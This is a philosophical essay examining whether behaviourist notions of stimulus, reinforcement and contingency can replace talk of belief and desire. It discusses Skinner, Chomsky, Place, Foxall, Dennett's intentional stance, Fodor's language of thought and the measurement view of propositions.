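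Suppose a rat has so far pressed the lever only with its paws. If it would also press with its nose, the pellets have strengthened pressing in general, not just paw pressing. We can't learn this from a list of its actual presses. Place conceded that the terms "stimulus class" and "response class" are intensional in the sense that they range over possible as well as actual cases. He had once thought that Skinner could replace intensional language with extensional language, but by 1999 he no longer thought that even trying to do so made sense if "intensional" is understood this way.

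Place insisted, however, that a term can range over possible cases without being opaque. If the rat's hundredth press belongs to the class, and that press jammed the dispenser, then the press that jammed the dispenser belongs to the class. But in a report of what someone believes, swapping one description for another in this way can make a true report false. Place therefore still objected to using opaque language to explain speech. He regarded opaque clauses as quotations of what someone says or might say, and thought that using them to explain language is circular.

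He also doubted that reports of what animals want are opaque. If a dog wants its master to throw a stick, and the stick is four feet long, we can still say that the dog wants him to throw a four-foot stick. This works if we mean a particular stick. But if the dog would have been just as keen on a two-foot stick, including the length in what it wants is misleading. We could find out whether the length matters to the dog with the kind of test Reynolds gave his pigeons, without the dog having to say anything.

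*Are Foxall's Intentions Good?* (2007), Marc Branch's commentary on Foxall's work, made a broader claim than Moore's. As Foxall reports it, Branch argued that radical behaviourism is not strictly extensional because it uses theoretical terms such as "operant", which names a class of responses that the same consequences strengthen together. Foxall replied that Branch had confused theoretical terms with intentional ones. Any science needs theoretical terms and can use them without ascribing beliefs or desires to anything.

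Foxall is right that a theoretical term need not be intentional. "Electron" is theoretical, and physicists do not credit electrons with attitudes. But Branch's conclusion is also correct on the strict definition of an extensional language that Foxall quotes. That definition covers predicates as well as names, so any two predicates that apply to the same things must be interchangeable. If we count only actual presses, "press" and "paw press" apply to the same events in our rat's case. Yet "The pellets strengthened only pressing" may be true while "The pellets strengthened only paw pressing" is false.

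Reynolds's pigeons raise the same problem for the word "stimulus". During training the key was red exactly when it showed a triangle. "The bird pecked because the key was red" could be true even if "The bird pecked because the key showed a triangle" was false. As in the earlier example about cordates and renates, this difference comes from the word "because" and has nothing to do with anyone's mind.

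Reports of belief are opaque in a further way. Unlike statements about control, they can become false when we refer to the same property in different words. If red controls the bird's pecking, and red is also the colour of the experimenter's car, then the colour of the experimenter's car controls the bird's pecking. But a person who believes that red signals food need not believe that the colour of the experimenter's car signals food.

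### Is "reinforcer" circular?

Critics have also charged that the term "reinforcer" is circular. Skinner denied that defining reinforcers by their effects was circular, because experiments show which stimuli have the effect. Chomsky accepted the definition for the study of schedules of reinforcement, but he objected to Skinner's law of conditioning, a version of the law of effect. The law states that a response becomes stronger if a reinforcing stimulus follows it. If we substitute the definition into the law, it becomes the tautology that a response becomes stronger if it is followed by something that strengthens it.

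Reinforcement could be both an empirical discovery and a matter of definition. Experiments showed that pellets strengthen lever pressing in a hungry rat, and they might have come out differently. But no experiment could show that a reinforcer fails to reinforce, because "reinforcer" means something that strengthens the behaviour it follows.

In "On the Circularity of the Law of Effect" (1950), the psychologist Paul Meehl had already proposed a way to avoid the circle. An experimenter who finds that pellets strengthen lever pressing can predict that they will also strengthen other responses the rat can learn, such as pulling a chain or turning left in a maze. Meehl called a reinforcer that works across situations in this way "trans-situational". His weak law of effect is that all reinforcers are trans-situational, and his strong law is that every increase in the strength of a response involves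 a trans-situational reinforcer. Experiments could count against either law, so neither is a tautology.

Meehl's answer removes the circularity, though the weak law presumably needs qualifications. Chomsky remarked that the same object may reinforce, punish or go unnoticed, depending on the experimental arrangement. Hunger also matters. Psychologists would have to state these conditions in advance to avoid explaining away every failure.

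Defining something by its effects does not give it truth conditions. Arsenic is a poison because of what it does to those who swallow it. If a toxicologist predicts that it will kill an animal and the animal thrives, the error is in the prediction, not in the arsenic. Similarly, the sentence "Pellets reinforce this rat's pressing" is false if the pellets have no effect, but the pellets themselves are neither true nor false. The rat's belief on the morning of the jam, by contrast, was itself false. The rat also still wanted food that morning, even though the desire went unsatisfied and nothing reinforced the pressing.

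Skinner did not always use "reinforce" so strictly. Chomsky collected passages from *Verbal Behavior* where readers centuries in the future reinforce a writer, and where parents find it reinforcing to hear words that are not there in a baby's babbling. If something can reinforce us without existing, sentences about reinforcement have Chisholm's mark of existence, which "The pellet reinforced pressing" lacks. Chomsky concluded that Skinner was using "X is reinforced by Y" as a cover for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and similar phrases. A behaviourist could answer that the real reinforcer is something present, perhaps the sounds the parent hears or the writer's own rereading of a page. But this is only a suggestion until someone identifies the event independently and shows that it strengthens the behaviour, as experimenters do with pellets.

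In the laboratory, "stimulus" and "reinforcer" are free of content because the things they pick out cannot be mistaken, not because every sentence containing them is extensional. When Reynolds's second bird pecked at red during the test, no food came. The bird was wrong if it believed that pecking at red would bring food, but not if red merely controlled its pecking, in which case it would just have pecked less as the test went on. Both descriptions fit what the bird did. We can draw this distinction for a pigeon at a key, but it disappears in the passages of *Verbal Behavior* where "control" means reference and "reinforcement" means wanting.

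## Can belief and desire be restated as histories of reinforcement?

Skinner tried to restate everyday talk of purposes and beliefs in his own vocabulary, as talk about what people have done before and what resulted. If he succeeded, "the rat wants food" would be a loose report of the rat's history, and its lever pressing would need no further explanation. Chisholm's argument that such talk is irreducible rested on the failure of particular definitions, so each new attempt is worth considering.

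### Skinner's paraphrases

In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), Skinner discussed the remark that men set nets in order to catch fish. Foxall quotes his comment, "The 'order' is temporal." On this reading, the remark means only that men set the nets before they catch the fish.

But an act can have a purpose that it never achieves. A fisherman whose nets come up empty still set them in order to catch fish. An act can also have a regular result that isn't its purpose. Setting nets wets the fisherman's hands every time, but he doesn't set them in order to get wet hands.

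Skinner's own theory allows a better paraphrase, that the man sets his nets because he caught fish when he set them before. This explanation still holds if today's net comes up empty, and it explains why he is after fish and not wet hands, since wet hands presumably never reinforced anything. But someone who has only read about nets can set one to catch fish without ever having caught any that way. And if earlier catches brought the fisherman both fish and his father's praise, we can't tell from the paraphrase which he is after this morning.

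In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner considered a man who is moving papers about on his desk and says, "I am looking for my glasses." According to Skinner, the man is reporting the variables that control his behaviour, not describing the behaviour further. Skinner thought he might as well say that his glasses are lost, that he will stop once he finds them, or that acting this way has led him to them before.

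None of these restatements is equivalent to "he is looking for his glasses". A man who has lost his glasses may have given up looking for them. A man who is hunting for a letter may stop shuffling papers when his glasses turn up, because he can now read the labels on his files. Moving papers has probably uncovered a man's keys, pen and unpaid bills as well as his glasses, so his history is the same whichever of them he wants now. And if he bought the glasses yesterday and has never lost a pair before, it is false that moving papers has uncovered his glasses in the past, yet he is still looking for them.

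The philosopher Norman Malcolm added that the man doesn't need to consult his past to know what he is looking for. Willard Day, a behaviour analyst, replied that Malcolm had confused two problems, how to analyse the words people use to describe behaviour and how to test whether those descriptions are true. Foxall sides with Malcolm, and is right that the man's sentence and Skinner's paraphrases differ in meaning. But he also says that such a first-person remark cannot be verified in itself, which seems too strong. If the man picks up his glasses, puts them aside and goes on searching, we have good reason to think he was looking for something else. We can check his remark this way even though he can know what he wants without checking.

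### A behavioural definition of "sign"

A more careful attempt begins with the notion of a sign, which is simpler than that of purpose. Chisholm had criticised the idea that a bell is a sign of food for a dog if it acts as a substitute for food. If the bell must have all the effects of food, he argued, the dog should try to eat it. If it must have the effects that only food has, only food could be a sign of food.

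Suppes answered with a definition in terms of probabilities. Let $R_n$ be the dog's salivating on trial $n$, $F_n$ the arrival of food and $B_n$ the ringing of the bell. After $n$ trials, the bell is a sign of food for the dog if

$$
\begin{aligned}
&P(R_1 \mid F_1) \approx 1\\
&P(R_1 \mid B_1, \neg F_1) \approx 0\\
&P(B_m, F_m) \approx 1 \text{ and } P(R_m \mid B_m, F_m) \approx 1 \quad \text{for } 1 < m \le n\\
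&P(R_{n'} \mid B_{n'}, \neg F_{n'}) \approx 1 \quad \text{for } n' > n
\end{aligned}
$$

Before training, the dog salivates at food but not at the bell. After the bell and food occur together over a series of training trials, the dog salivates at the bell even without food. This description avoids Chisholm's dilemma because the bell has to produce only one of the effects of food. It also contains no intentional terms.

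As written, the last condition covers every later trial. If the bell keeps ringing without food and the dog eventually stops salivating, the definition implies that the bell was never a sign. A time limit would fix that. A dog that has just eaten its fill is a harder problem. It doesn't salivate when the bell rings, so by the definition the bell is not a sign of food for it, but the dog may know that food is coming and not care. Suppes specified a hungry dog, which is sensible in an experiment, but he also had to, because what a dog does when it expects food depends on whether it wants food.

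### Why belief and desire need each other

The same thing happens when we try to restate beliefs about parties. Jay, who wants to avoid Sally, has heard that she will be at tonight's party. We might try to restate his belief as follows:

*Jay believes that Sally will be at the party if and only if he stays away.*

This works only because Jay wants to avoid Sally. If he were in love with her, the same belief would lead him to go to the party. So we add the desire, and say that Jay stays away if he wants to avoid Sally. But "wants to avoid Sally" needs a behavioural restatement too. "Leaves any room she enters" fails, because he will stay if she is wearing a mask and he takes her for someone else. He leaves the rooms that he *believes* she has entered, so the restatement of the desire contains a belief.

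We could try to remove that belief by requiring Sally to be in plain view, but Jay may still think he is looking at her twin. We could rule out the twin by requiring that someone has just told him it is Sally, but he may think the speaker is joking. Even if he recognises her, he may stay because he believes an old friend will arrive at nine and wants to see the friend more than he wants to avoid Sally. Each repair so far has either left out a case or used another term for a belief or desire.

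Replacing the mental words with Jay's history does not help. Perhaps meetings with Sally have gone badly for him, and people who told him where she would be have usually been right. Even with exactly this history, Jay will go to the party if he thinks tonight's informant has mixed up the dates.

A little arithmetic shows how much one choice leaves open. Suppose Jay gives probability $p$ to Sally's coming, a meeting with her would cost him $c$, and the party is otherwise worth $b$ to him. If he weighs these in the standard way, he stays at home when

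$$pc > b$$

Let $b$ be 1. Jay stays at home if he is nearly sure she will come and mildly dislikes her ($p = 0.9$, $c = 2$). He also stays at home if he thinks she is unlikely to come but dreads her ($p = 0.2$, $c = 10$), so his staying at home is consistent with either combination of belief and desire.

Observing more of Jay's choices narrows down what he might believe and want. We could let him choose between a prize if Sally turns up and the same prize if a coin lands heads. If he prefers to bet on Sally, he presumably thinks she is more likely than not to come. Frank Ramsey and later theorists of subjective probability showed how a rich and consistent enough set of preferences can fix degrees of belief and strengths of desire together. So although the interdependence of belief and desire prevents us from translating them one at a time, a person's choices as a whole may still determine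 them. But the inference from Jay's bets relies on assumptions about his mind. He has to believe that we will pay, and he has to want the prize equally whether or not Sally comes. Someone who dreads seeing her might value the prize more if she does come, as a consolation.

Suppes sketched a different solution, by analogy with a computer that checks a sentence against the information in its memory. Whether John believes that there are lions in Alaska would depend on what he has encoded, not on what is in Alaska. This may be a good start on a theory of belief, but it needs an account of which of John's states are beliefs and what they encode. It also no longer refers to his history of reinforcement.

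### The hold-up

Dennett (1978), in *Skinner skinned*, argues against Skinner with the case of a man who hands over his wallet when a robber points a gun at him and demands it. The man has never been robbed before, so he has never been reinforced for handing over a wallet. A behaviourist has to say that the act isn't really new and belongs to some kind of response that past consequences have strengthened, but it is hard to say which kind. The man has no practice in giving up his possessions to armed strangers. If people have threatened him before, it may have been over something he had said, and an apology settled the matter, yet he doesn't apologise to the robber. Dennett's own explanation is that the man wants to avoid harm, believes he is under threat and does what he believes the robber wants.

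Dennett compared the behaviourist's explanation to that of a doctor in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Nobody has a record of the earlier episodes, so the behaviourist infers that they must have happened and that they resembled the hold-up in whatever respect the theory requires.

This is a fair complaint about invented histories, but we can invent beliefs just as easily. If the man had refused to hand over his wallet, we could have said that he thought the gun was a toy. Dennett's explanation is better only because we can also use it to predict what would change the man's behaviour. If someone convinces him that the gun is a toy, he will probably keep his wallet.

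Place answered Dennett in "Skinner Re-Skinned" (1987), and Dennett responded in "Skinner Placed" (1987). They agreed that Skinner's reasons for rejecting mentalistic explanation were bad. Place remarked elsewhere that an explanation isn't unscientific just because no scientist devised it. But he thought that Skinner's analysis of behaviour survived more or less intact without those reasons, and that Dennett's position left no room for it.

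Place's objection to mentalism was narrower than Skinner's, because it concerned only the quotations that Place found in opaque clauses. In *Conceptual Analysis and the Behaviourist Repudiation of Mentalism*, Place (1999) admitted that this argument doesn't exclude such quotations when the agent's own wording of the problem clearly determines what he does. It also doesn't exclude "notice", "expect" or "recognise", which need not imply that the subject has a language.

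Place also used Skinner's notion of a rule, which suggests the best behaviourist reply to the hold-up. A rule is a verbal stimulus that controls behaviour by "specifying a contingency" (a situation, an act and a consequence). "Your money or your life" specifies all three. The man therefore needs only a history of acting on what people tell him, which everyone has, rather than a history of robberies.

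This is much more plausible than a search for forgotten threats. But the contingency the robber specifies may not exist. If the gun is empty, the man won't die whatever he does with his wallet, and he hands it over anyway. He is responding to what the robber says, which may be false. "Specifying a contingency" therefore reintroduces content in behaviourist terms.

### Patterns over years

In Howard Rachlin's teleological behaviourism, mental terms name patterns of overt behaviour that extend over time, rather than single acts or the events that precede them. Dutra quotes the claim that such behaviour "does not just reveal the mind; it *is* the mind". Rachlin looked for an act's "final cause", meaning the larger pattern it belongs to, whereas cognitive psychologists look for the mechanisms inside the animal that produce it. An appetiser belongs to a meal, the meal to a good diet and the diet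 to a healthy life. This does not require later events to cause earlier ones, because the appetiser is part of the pattern, as a movement is part of a symphony.

This solves part of the problem with Jay. We don't have to work out what he wants from a single party, since wanting to avoid Sally would be a pattern across many parties, phone calls and changes of route. Rachlin also accepted what his view implies about machines. He imagined marrying Dolly II, a mechanical doll that behaves exactly like a human being, and learning from an autopsy after their fiftieth wedding anniversary that she was a machine. He concluded that she had loved him.

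The main difficulty is that people act on beliefs and desires before any pattern of behaviour exists. Dutra notes that we often want to explain behaviour that is still in progress, and we can't wait until Lucy dies to find out whether she eats carrots for the sake of a healthy life. Foxall recounts an example from the philosopher Robert Kane, in which a man who drinks four beers every night notices his midriff and resolves to drink only two. The next evening he has two, feels tempted by a third and goes home. Rachlin treats self-control as continuing a pattern that is hard to interrupt, but this man shows self-control by interrupting the only pattern he has, which is drinking four beers a night.

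Rachlin could say that the man's behaviour over the following months makes the first evening an act of self-control. But if a bus kills him on his way home, he still left the pub because of his resolution, unlike the man at the next table, who left after two beers because he was bored. Rachlin could appeal instead to what the man would have done had he lived. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a disposition, which is not overt behaviour.

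To avoid having to wait for the rest of Lucy's life, Dutra proposes connecting her eating carrots with other things she does now, such as walking regularly and not smoking, and with patterns common in her society. This helps with Lucy but not with the drinker, whose other habits may all be unchanged on the first evening. Dutra also explains Martha's attempt to teach Tom to say "It's raining" by connecting it to Tom's learning. If Tom never learns, that connection is missing, even though Martha was still trying to teach him. Dutra could appeal to what such lessons usually achieve, but Martha might give the same lesson just to impress Tom's parents, without trying to teach him.

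### Foxall's intentional behaviourism

Foxall (2007) responds to these failures by giving up on translation and argues, in *Intentional Behaviorism*, that a complete account of human behaviour needs both vocabularies. Contingencies are generally enough to predict and control behaviour in the laboratory, but in his view they leave three gaps in explaining it.

One gap concerns continuity, or why behaviour persists from one occasion to the next and spreads to new situations. Behaviour analysts say that reinforcement strengthens a whole class of responses, but Foxall thinks this describes generalisation without explaining it. He also discusses a hungry pigeon that has learnt to peck when a red light signals food. When the experimenter stops the food, the pigeon goes on pecking. The light is then still a discriminative stimulus for the pigeon but not for the experimenter, and Foxall thinks that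 describing it this way already credits the pigeon with a perspective.

Another gap is at what Foxall calls the personal level, where the man looking for his glasses knows what he is doing without studying his past. Experiments give this some support, since human subjects often fail to adjust when the experimenter changes the schedule of reinforcement. Lowe, Harzem and Hughes suggested in 1978 that the subjects' behaviour follows cues they produce themselves, which vary from person to person. Lowe later developed the idea that people act on rules they form about the contingencies. Such a rule describes how the subject thinks the schedule works, and it can be wrong.

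The remaining gap concerns how to limit interpretations of behaviour outside the laboratory, where many different histories could have led to the same act and one act can have several consequences. Foxall borrows an example from Anscombe in which a man moves his arm, works a pump, refills a water supply and poisons the people who drink from it, all with the same movements. An observer who doesn't know the man's history could claim that any of these consequences maintains his pumping. Foxall thinks we can choose among these explanations only by saying what the man believes and wants.

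Foxall prescribes a three-stage method to keep people from filling these gaps with whatever beliefs come to mind. The first stage is "theoretical minimalism". For a shopper, this means describing her purchases only in terms of her situation, her past purchases and their consequences, and testing whether she maximises some measurable benefit and, if so, which. The second stage, intentional interpretation, may begin only when the tests have succeeded and this kind of explanation can explain no more. If she keeps buying a smaller treat now although a better one is available next week, the researcher may then ask what she believes about the two and how much she values each at the moment of choice. In the final stage, researchers check whether the interpretation agrees with cognitive theory and yields hypotheses that behavioural economists and neuroeconomists can test.

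Foxall treats beliefs and desires as "placeholders" in a way of talking, not as causes. He ascribes them on the basis of long patterns of behaviour and, where possible, evidence about the brain that makes evolutionary sense. He limits them to human beings, because only a creature with language can appreciate the difference between transparent and opaque sentences.

This last restriction undermines part of his case. He illustrates the gap in continuity with a pigeon and with Taylor's jumping rat, but he also holds that contingencies adequately explain animal behaviour. If they do, persistence and generalisation don't by themselves require an appeal to beliefs, because pigeons and rats show both. His reason for the restriction is also doubtful, since a young child can want a biscuit long before she can tell one kind of sentence from another.

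### What the critics replied

In his 2008 reply to commentaries on his 2007 paper in *Behavior and Philosophy*, Foxall reports that William Baum and Max Hocutt both defended behaviourism by urging patience. Baum compared the influence of past reinforcement on present behaviour to Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance without any known mechanism. He thought we could accept such action until something better came along. Hocutt expected brain science to supply the mechanism, and objected that intentional terms don't explain continuity either. He likened Foxall's proposal to telling Newton that his physics needed divine intervention.

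Foxall replies that even Newton disliked action at a distance, and that a physiologist needs some idea of the decisions people make to recognise their basis in the brain. The second point has some force, but less than Foxall needs, because a physiologist could look for whatever change pellets leave in a rat without first deciding whether the rat has beliefs. Hocutt's question about what intentional terms explain is harder for Foxall to answer than he allows. If beliefs are not causes, it is unclear how the man's fear of the gun helps to explain why he gave up his wallet, beyond making the act intelligible to us. Dennett's explanation of the hold-up avoids this problem if the belief helped to produce the act.

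Foxall's preferred evidence against Baum is Baum's own writing. Baum holds that a science of behaviour must avoid words such as "believe" and "expect" or carefully redefine them. Yet in his textbook he counts "running a race in order to qualify for the Olympics" as a behavioural event and describes a driving instructor who explains things so that a learner will know what to do. In *Intentional Behaviorism And The Intentional Scheme*, Lacey (2007) goes further than Foxall. According to Foxall, Lacey thinks that behaviourists use intentional explanation all the time, in their scientific papers as well as popular books, and that no science could proceed without it.

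The convenience of a phrase is weak evidence that people need it. Astronomers say that the sun rises, but they can replace the phrase whenever it matters. The runner is a better example than the driving instructor because a history of reinforcement can't replace talk of her beliefs and desires, since she may never have qualified for anything and may come last.

François Tonneau made the most effective criticism. He argued that behaviour analysis is not incomplete just because talk of belief can't be translated into its terms, any more than natural selection is incomplete because theological language can't be translated into biology. Foxall accepts the comparison but replies that behaviour analysts promised a complete explanation in one vocabulary and then used another. That charge of inconsistency would not apply to a behaviourist who kept the promise. Tonneau also thought that Foxall overestimated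 how well contingencies predict behaviour, and he urged behaviourists to look for causes further back in time. Foxall says we need intentional terms because nobody can recover those histories.

### Missing data or missing content?

The psychiatrist Niall McLaren, whom Foxall quotes, calls it "just impossible" to work out how a person's behaviour was reinforced years earlier when nobody kept records. He is surely right, but an unknown history is not in itself a reason to ascribe beliefs. If nobody measured how a coin was spinning, we can't explain why it landed heads, but that gives us no reason to ascribe a desire to the coin. Foxall calls imagined learning histories "stopgaps", and the term also fits beliefs that we ascribe only because the records are missing.

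It is more useful to ask what would be left to explain if we had the records of reinforcement. For the pigeon and the red light, probably nothing would be left, because we can predict from the pigeon's history that it will peck and then slow down, whether or not we add that it expects food.

Lowe's human subjects are different, because the experimenters knew the schedule and it failed to predict what the subjects did. A behaviourist can attribute this failure to each subject's unrecorded past, and the subjects' private rules were only inferred. Still, if someone tells us that fast pressing delays the payment and then presses slowly, her description is a better guide to her behaviour than the schedule is, even though the schedule contains no such delay.

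In the hold-up example, a complete record of every sound the victim has heard and every consequence of his movements would show that a friend told him this morning that the local robbers carry toy guns. Suppose a second victim read the same news in a paper, a third heard it in Welsh, and a fourth worked it out from a display of replicas in a shop window. All four are now more likely to refuse. What they heard or saw had almost nothing physical in common, but it gave each of them reason to believe that the guns are toys.

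A behaviourist could trace how each man came to respond to English, newsprint, Welsh or shop windows as he does. But if a fifth man receives the news in a code that he and his sister invented last night, we have to work out what the message says to predict what he will do. Fuller records would help because they would include the invention of the code, but we would be using them to work out what the message says. Behaviour analysts who study how people learn to treat different stimuli as equivalent also hope to explain this kind of grouping by contingencies. If they succeed, they will have explained how reinforcement can make someone sensitive to what a message says.

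## Do that-clauses show what a mental state is?

The man who decodes his sister's message comes to believe that the local robbers carry toy guns. We use a sentence to identify his belief, much as we use a number to identify his height. The number doesn't show that he has a number inside him, and the sentence doesn't by itself show that something in his head has the form of a sentence. If his state does have the structure of the that-clause, believers contain something sentence-like that stimuli and reinforcers don't. If the clause is only our way of describing the state, the contrast between content and reinforcement may lie mostly in our descriptions.

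Creatures without language are a good test, because they have no sentences of their own for a that-clause to copy. Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, then swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, runs on to the oak and scratches at the trunk. Most people would say the dog thinks that the cat went up the oak. If they are right, the dog has a false belief.

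### A sentence in the head

Jerry Fodor gave the most literal answer. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that thinkers have an inner system of symbols, with its own grammar, that nobody speaks or has to learn. On this view, to believe that the cat is up the oak is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, draw conclusions from it and act on it. Someone who only hopes this has the same inner sentence but uses it differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives the dog's inner sentence the form $Rxy$, where $R$ stands for the relation of being up something, $x$ for the cat and $y$ for the tree.

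Fodor's main evidence was that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we should expect if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Inner sentences would also help to explain reasoning. Suppose you believe that the cat is up the oak or the maple, and then see that it isn't up the maple. A machine can conclude that the cat is up the oak just by manipulating symbols according to their shape, so a brain might do the same. And Ava, who thinks that Hesperus is shining but doesn't think that Phosphorus is, could have two inner names for Venus.

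The philosopher Elisabeth Camp doubts that many animals have states with this much structure. If a dog's thoughts have parts that can be recombined, a dog that can think it is chasing a cat must also be able to think that a cat is chasing it, and perhaps no dog can think that. The example is weak, because some dogs do run from cats that chase them. But even if Camp is right about dogs, her objection shows only that we shouldn't assume an animal's mental state has all the structure of the that-clause we use to describe it.

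Robert Stalnaker objected that if ascribing a belief to a dog committed us to sentences in its head, such ascriptions would be far more speculative than they are. This seems right. A neighbour who says that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak has no theory of the dog's brain, and wouldn't take the remark back if anatomists found nothing sentence-like there. So the that-clause by itself is no evidence for an inner sentence. This doesn't refute Fodor, whose best argument starts from how thinkers reason and not from the grammar of ascriptions.

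On Fodor's view, content belongs to symbols inside an animal, and reinforcement consists of events that happen to it. The two don't compete, because pellets might have put the sentence "pressing brings food" into the rat. Whether they did would be a question about the rat's brain, and a record of its presses and pellets might not answer it.

### Predicting by assuming rationality

In a review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett repeated a programmer's remark that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was true enough to be useful to an opponent, although no line of the program stated such a rule. Dennett already had a theory of why such remarks work. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers a person trying to predict the moves of a chess computer they are playing against.

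The player could take the physical stance and work from the machine's actual state and the laws of nature. This can predict breakdowns ("Nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in"), but nobody could work out a chess move this way in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the steps of the program and assume that nothing breaks. Dennett thought that the best programs had already become too complex for this, even for their designers. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player works out the most rational move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information the machine has, and predicts that move. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good.

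We take the same stance towards a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We know which way it will go without knowing anything about its training. Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can predict its behaviour this way. He doesn't mind whether we speak of its beliefs or its "belief-analogues", since the predictions are the same.

On this account, a that-clause reveals very little about a system's internal processes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains this with Dennett's example of a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth has inner processes that model Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally has a quite different program that produces the same actions. Every belief we ascribe to Mary is equally useful for predicting what Ruth and Sally will do, so the intentional stance gives us no reason to ascribe it to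 one robot and not the other.

Dennett also noticed that we have some freedom to choose how many beliefs we ascribe. The mouse has to get from "there is a cat to the left" to "I had better not go left". We can credit it with a further belief, that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left, or with a rule that takes it straight from the first belief to the conclusion. Both descriptions yield the same prediction. If beliefs were inner sentences, there would presumably be a fact about whether the mouse had the extra one.

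Dennett used the intentional stance against Skinner too. He claimed that predictions about animals in Skinner's chambers are intentional predictions in disguise, because the chamber leaves the animal only one movement that would carry out the sensible action. Suppose we train a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and we then move the bar an inch further away. If training had attached a fixed set of movements to a stimulus, the mouse would jab its nose into the air.

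A behaviourist will say that food strengthened the mouse's bar-pressing, however the mouse gets there. Dennett replies with the example of a man rewarded for pushing the button under the longer of two pictures. If training had taught him to pick whichever picture really is longer, he should be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another. He won't be, because he picks the picture that seems longer.

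This is a good reply to anyone who defines the response by its actual effect, but a careful behaviourist needn't do that. Reynolds found which features of the key controlled his pigeons' pecking, and the same method could show that the arrowheads affect the man's choices. Dennett's description has the advantage of letting us predict the error before we run the test, provided we already know how the lines look to people.

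Foxall calls the behaviourist's approach the "contextual stance", by analogy with Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, contingencies of reinforcement and the content of beliefs and desires offer two ways to predict the same rat's behaviour. If both work, the success of the contextual stance is no reason to say that the rat lacks beliefs.

But Dennett's view may make it too easy to have beliefs. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that even a thermostat has them on this view, since we can usefully predict that it will turn on the heating by saying it "thinks" the room is cold. Dennett could answer that we don't need the intentional stance for a thermostat, whose design is simple, since he did say that the stance is useful when the other two are impractical. But then a rat would stop having beliefs if physiologists became good enough at predicting it by other means. Dennett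 accepted something close to this in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. The usefulness of a strategy can reasonably depend on who is using it, but it is much less plausible that whether the dog at the oak has made a mistake depends on this too.

Stich attacks the assumption of rationality. He thinks Dennett is wrong to claim that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked information or had other goals, and question his rationality only later. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change, Stich concludes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. An ideally rational boy would believe everything that follows from his other beliefs, so he couldn't get the sum wrong.

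In another of Stich's cases, Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known this at the time, because the theorem needed to derive the equation was proved six months after the accident. Oscar's defence depends on his not having believed something that his other beliefs entailed. We need to be able to say this about people, and we can't if the that-clauses we apply to them describe an ideal reasoner.

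Dennett allows for imperfect reasoners but argues that natural selection keeps them from being too imperfect. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which are not always true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat all similar foods as poisonous, even if most are harmless.

Stich would keep Dennett's idea but remove both the assumption of ideal rationality and the disregard for internal processes. In the case of animals, I think the reason for the second change is that we have to know something about how an animal learns to predict its characteristic mistakes, and the intentional stance was meant to work without that knowledge.

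### Propositions as numbers

Paul Churchland suggested in 1979 that "believes that it is raining" works like "weighs five kilograms", and Robert Matthews developed the comparison in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). Grammatically, "The stone weighs five kilograms" relates a stone to a number. The number is useful because relations among numbers match relations among weights, but the stone doesn't contain the number. On the measurement view, propositions index beliefs in the same way.

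Temperature shows what we may infer from an index and what we may not. Let $t(a)$ be the temperature we assign to $a$. We choose the numbers so that

$$a \text{ is at least as warm as } b \iff t(a) \ge t(b)$$

Many scales satisfy this condition. We can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit by

$$F = \tfrac{9}{5}C + 32$$

A room at 20 °C (68 °F) is warmer than one at 10 °C (50 °F) on either scale. The first number is twice the second only in Celsius, so "twice as hot" reflects our choice of scale rather than a fact about the rooms.

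Propositions are also related to one another. One may entail or contradict another, and two may be about the same tree. A belief that the cat is up the oak leads the dog to the oak, and normally keeps it from going to the maple. The proposition identifies the dog's state by that state's place in this pattern of causes and effects. This doesn't mean that the state has one part for the cat and another for the oak, just as writing a room's temperature as "20" doesn't mean that the temperature has two digits.

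This gives us a way to compare rival descriptions of the dog's belief. Perhaps it believes that the cat is up the oak, or only that the small furry thing is. If the dog would treat a squirrel in just the same way, the first description is too specific. If it would lose interest on smelling a squirrel, the second is too general. When two clauses don't differ over which things the dog would treat alike, choosing between them may be like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

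The comparison is limited because we know exactly which features of a temperature scale are arbitrary, but nobody has a similar result for belief. At least in Ava's case, the difference between "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" isn't arbitrary, because she would answer questions about each differently. For a dog, we have to judge each case separately.

Beliefs also differ from temperatures in an important way, because a belief can be mistaken. The dog is wrong about the cat, and the proposition we use to index its belief also determines when that belief is mistaken. The number we use to index a room's temperature has no such role, since a thermometer can be wrong about the room but the temperature itself can't be wrong about anything. A defender of the measurement view has to explain what makes it possible for a belief to be mistaken.

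Still, the measurement view removes much of the apparent opposition between content and reinforcement. The change that the pellets produced in the rat could be the same state that we index with "that pressing brings food". Talk of reinforcement would then describe how the state arose, and the that-clause would specify its place among the rat's other states. Fodor might be right that the state is an inner sentence, but we would have to discover this by studying the rat rather than the that-clause, as physicists had to study gases rather than numerals to find out what temperature is.

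### Quoting the believer

The quotations that Place found in opaque clauses, like indirect speech, give the gist of what the subject says or would say. In his example, Jones wants to smoke pot, and smoking pot is a criminal offence, but it doesn't follow that Jones wants to commit a criminal offence. If asked, Jones would say "I want to smoke pot", so reporting that he wants to commit a criminal offence misquotes him.

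Place took his example of the four-foot stick to confirm that opacity arises only where misquotation is possible, since a dog can't be misquoted. But a description can be wrong even when there are no words to misreport, because the length of the stick may or may not matter to the dog.

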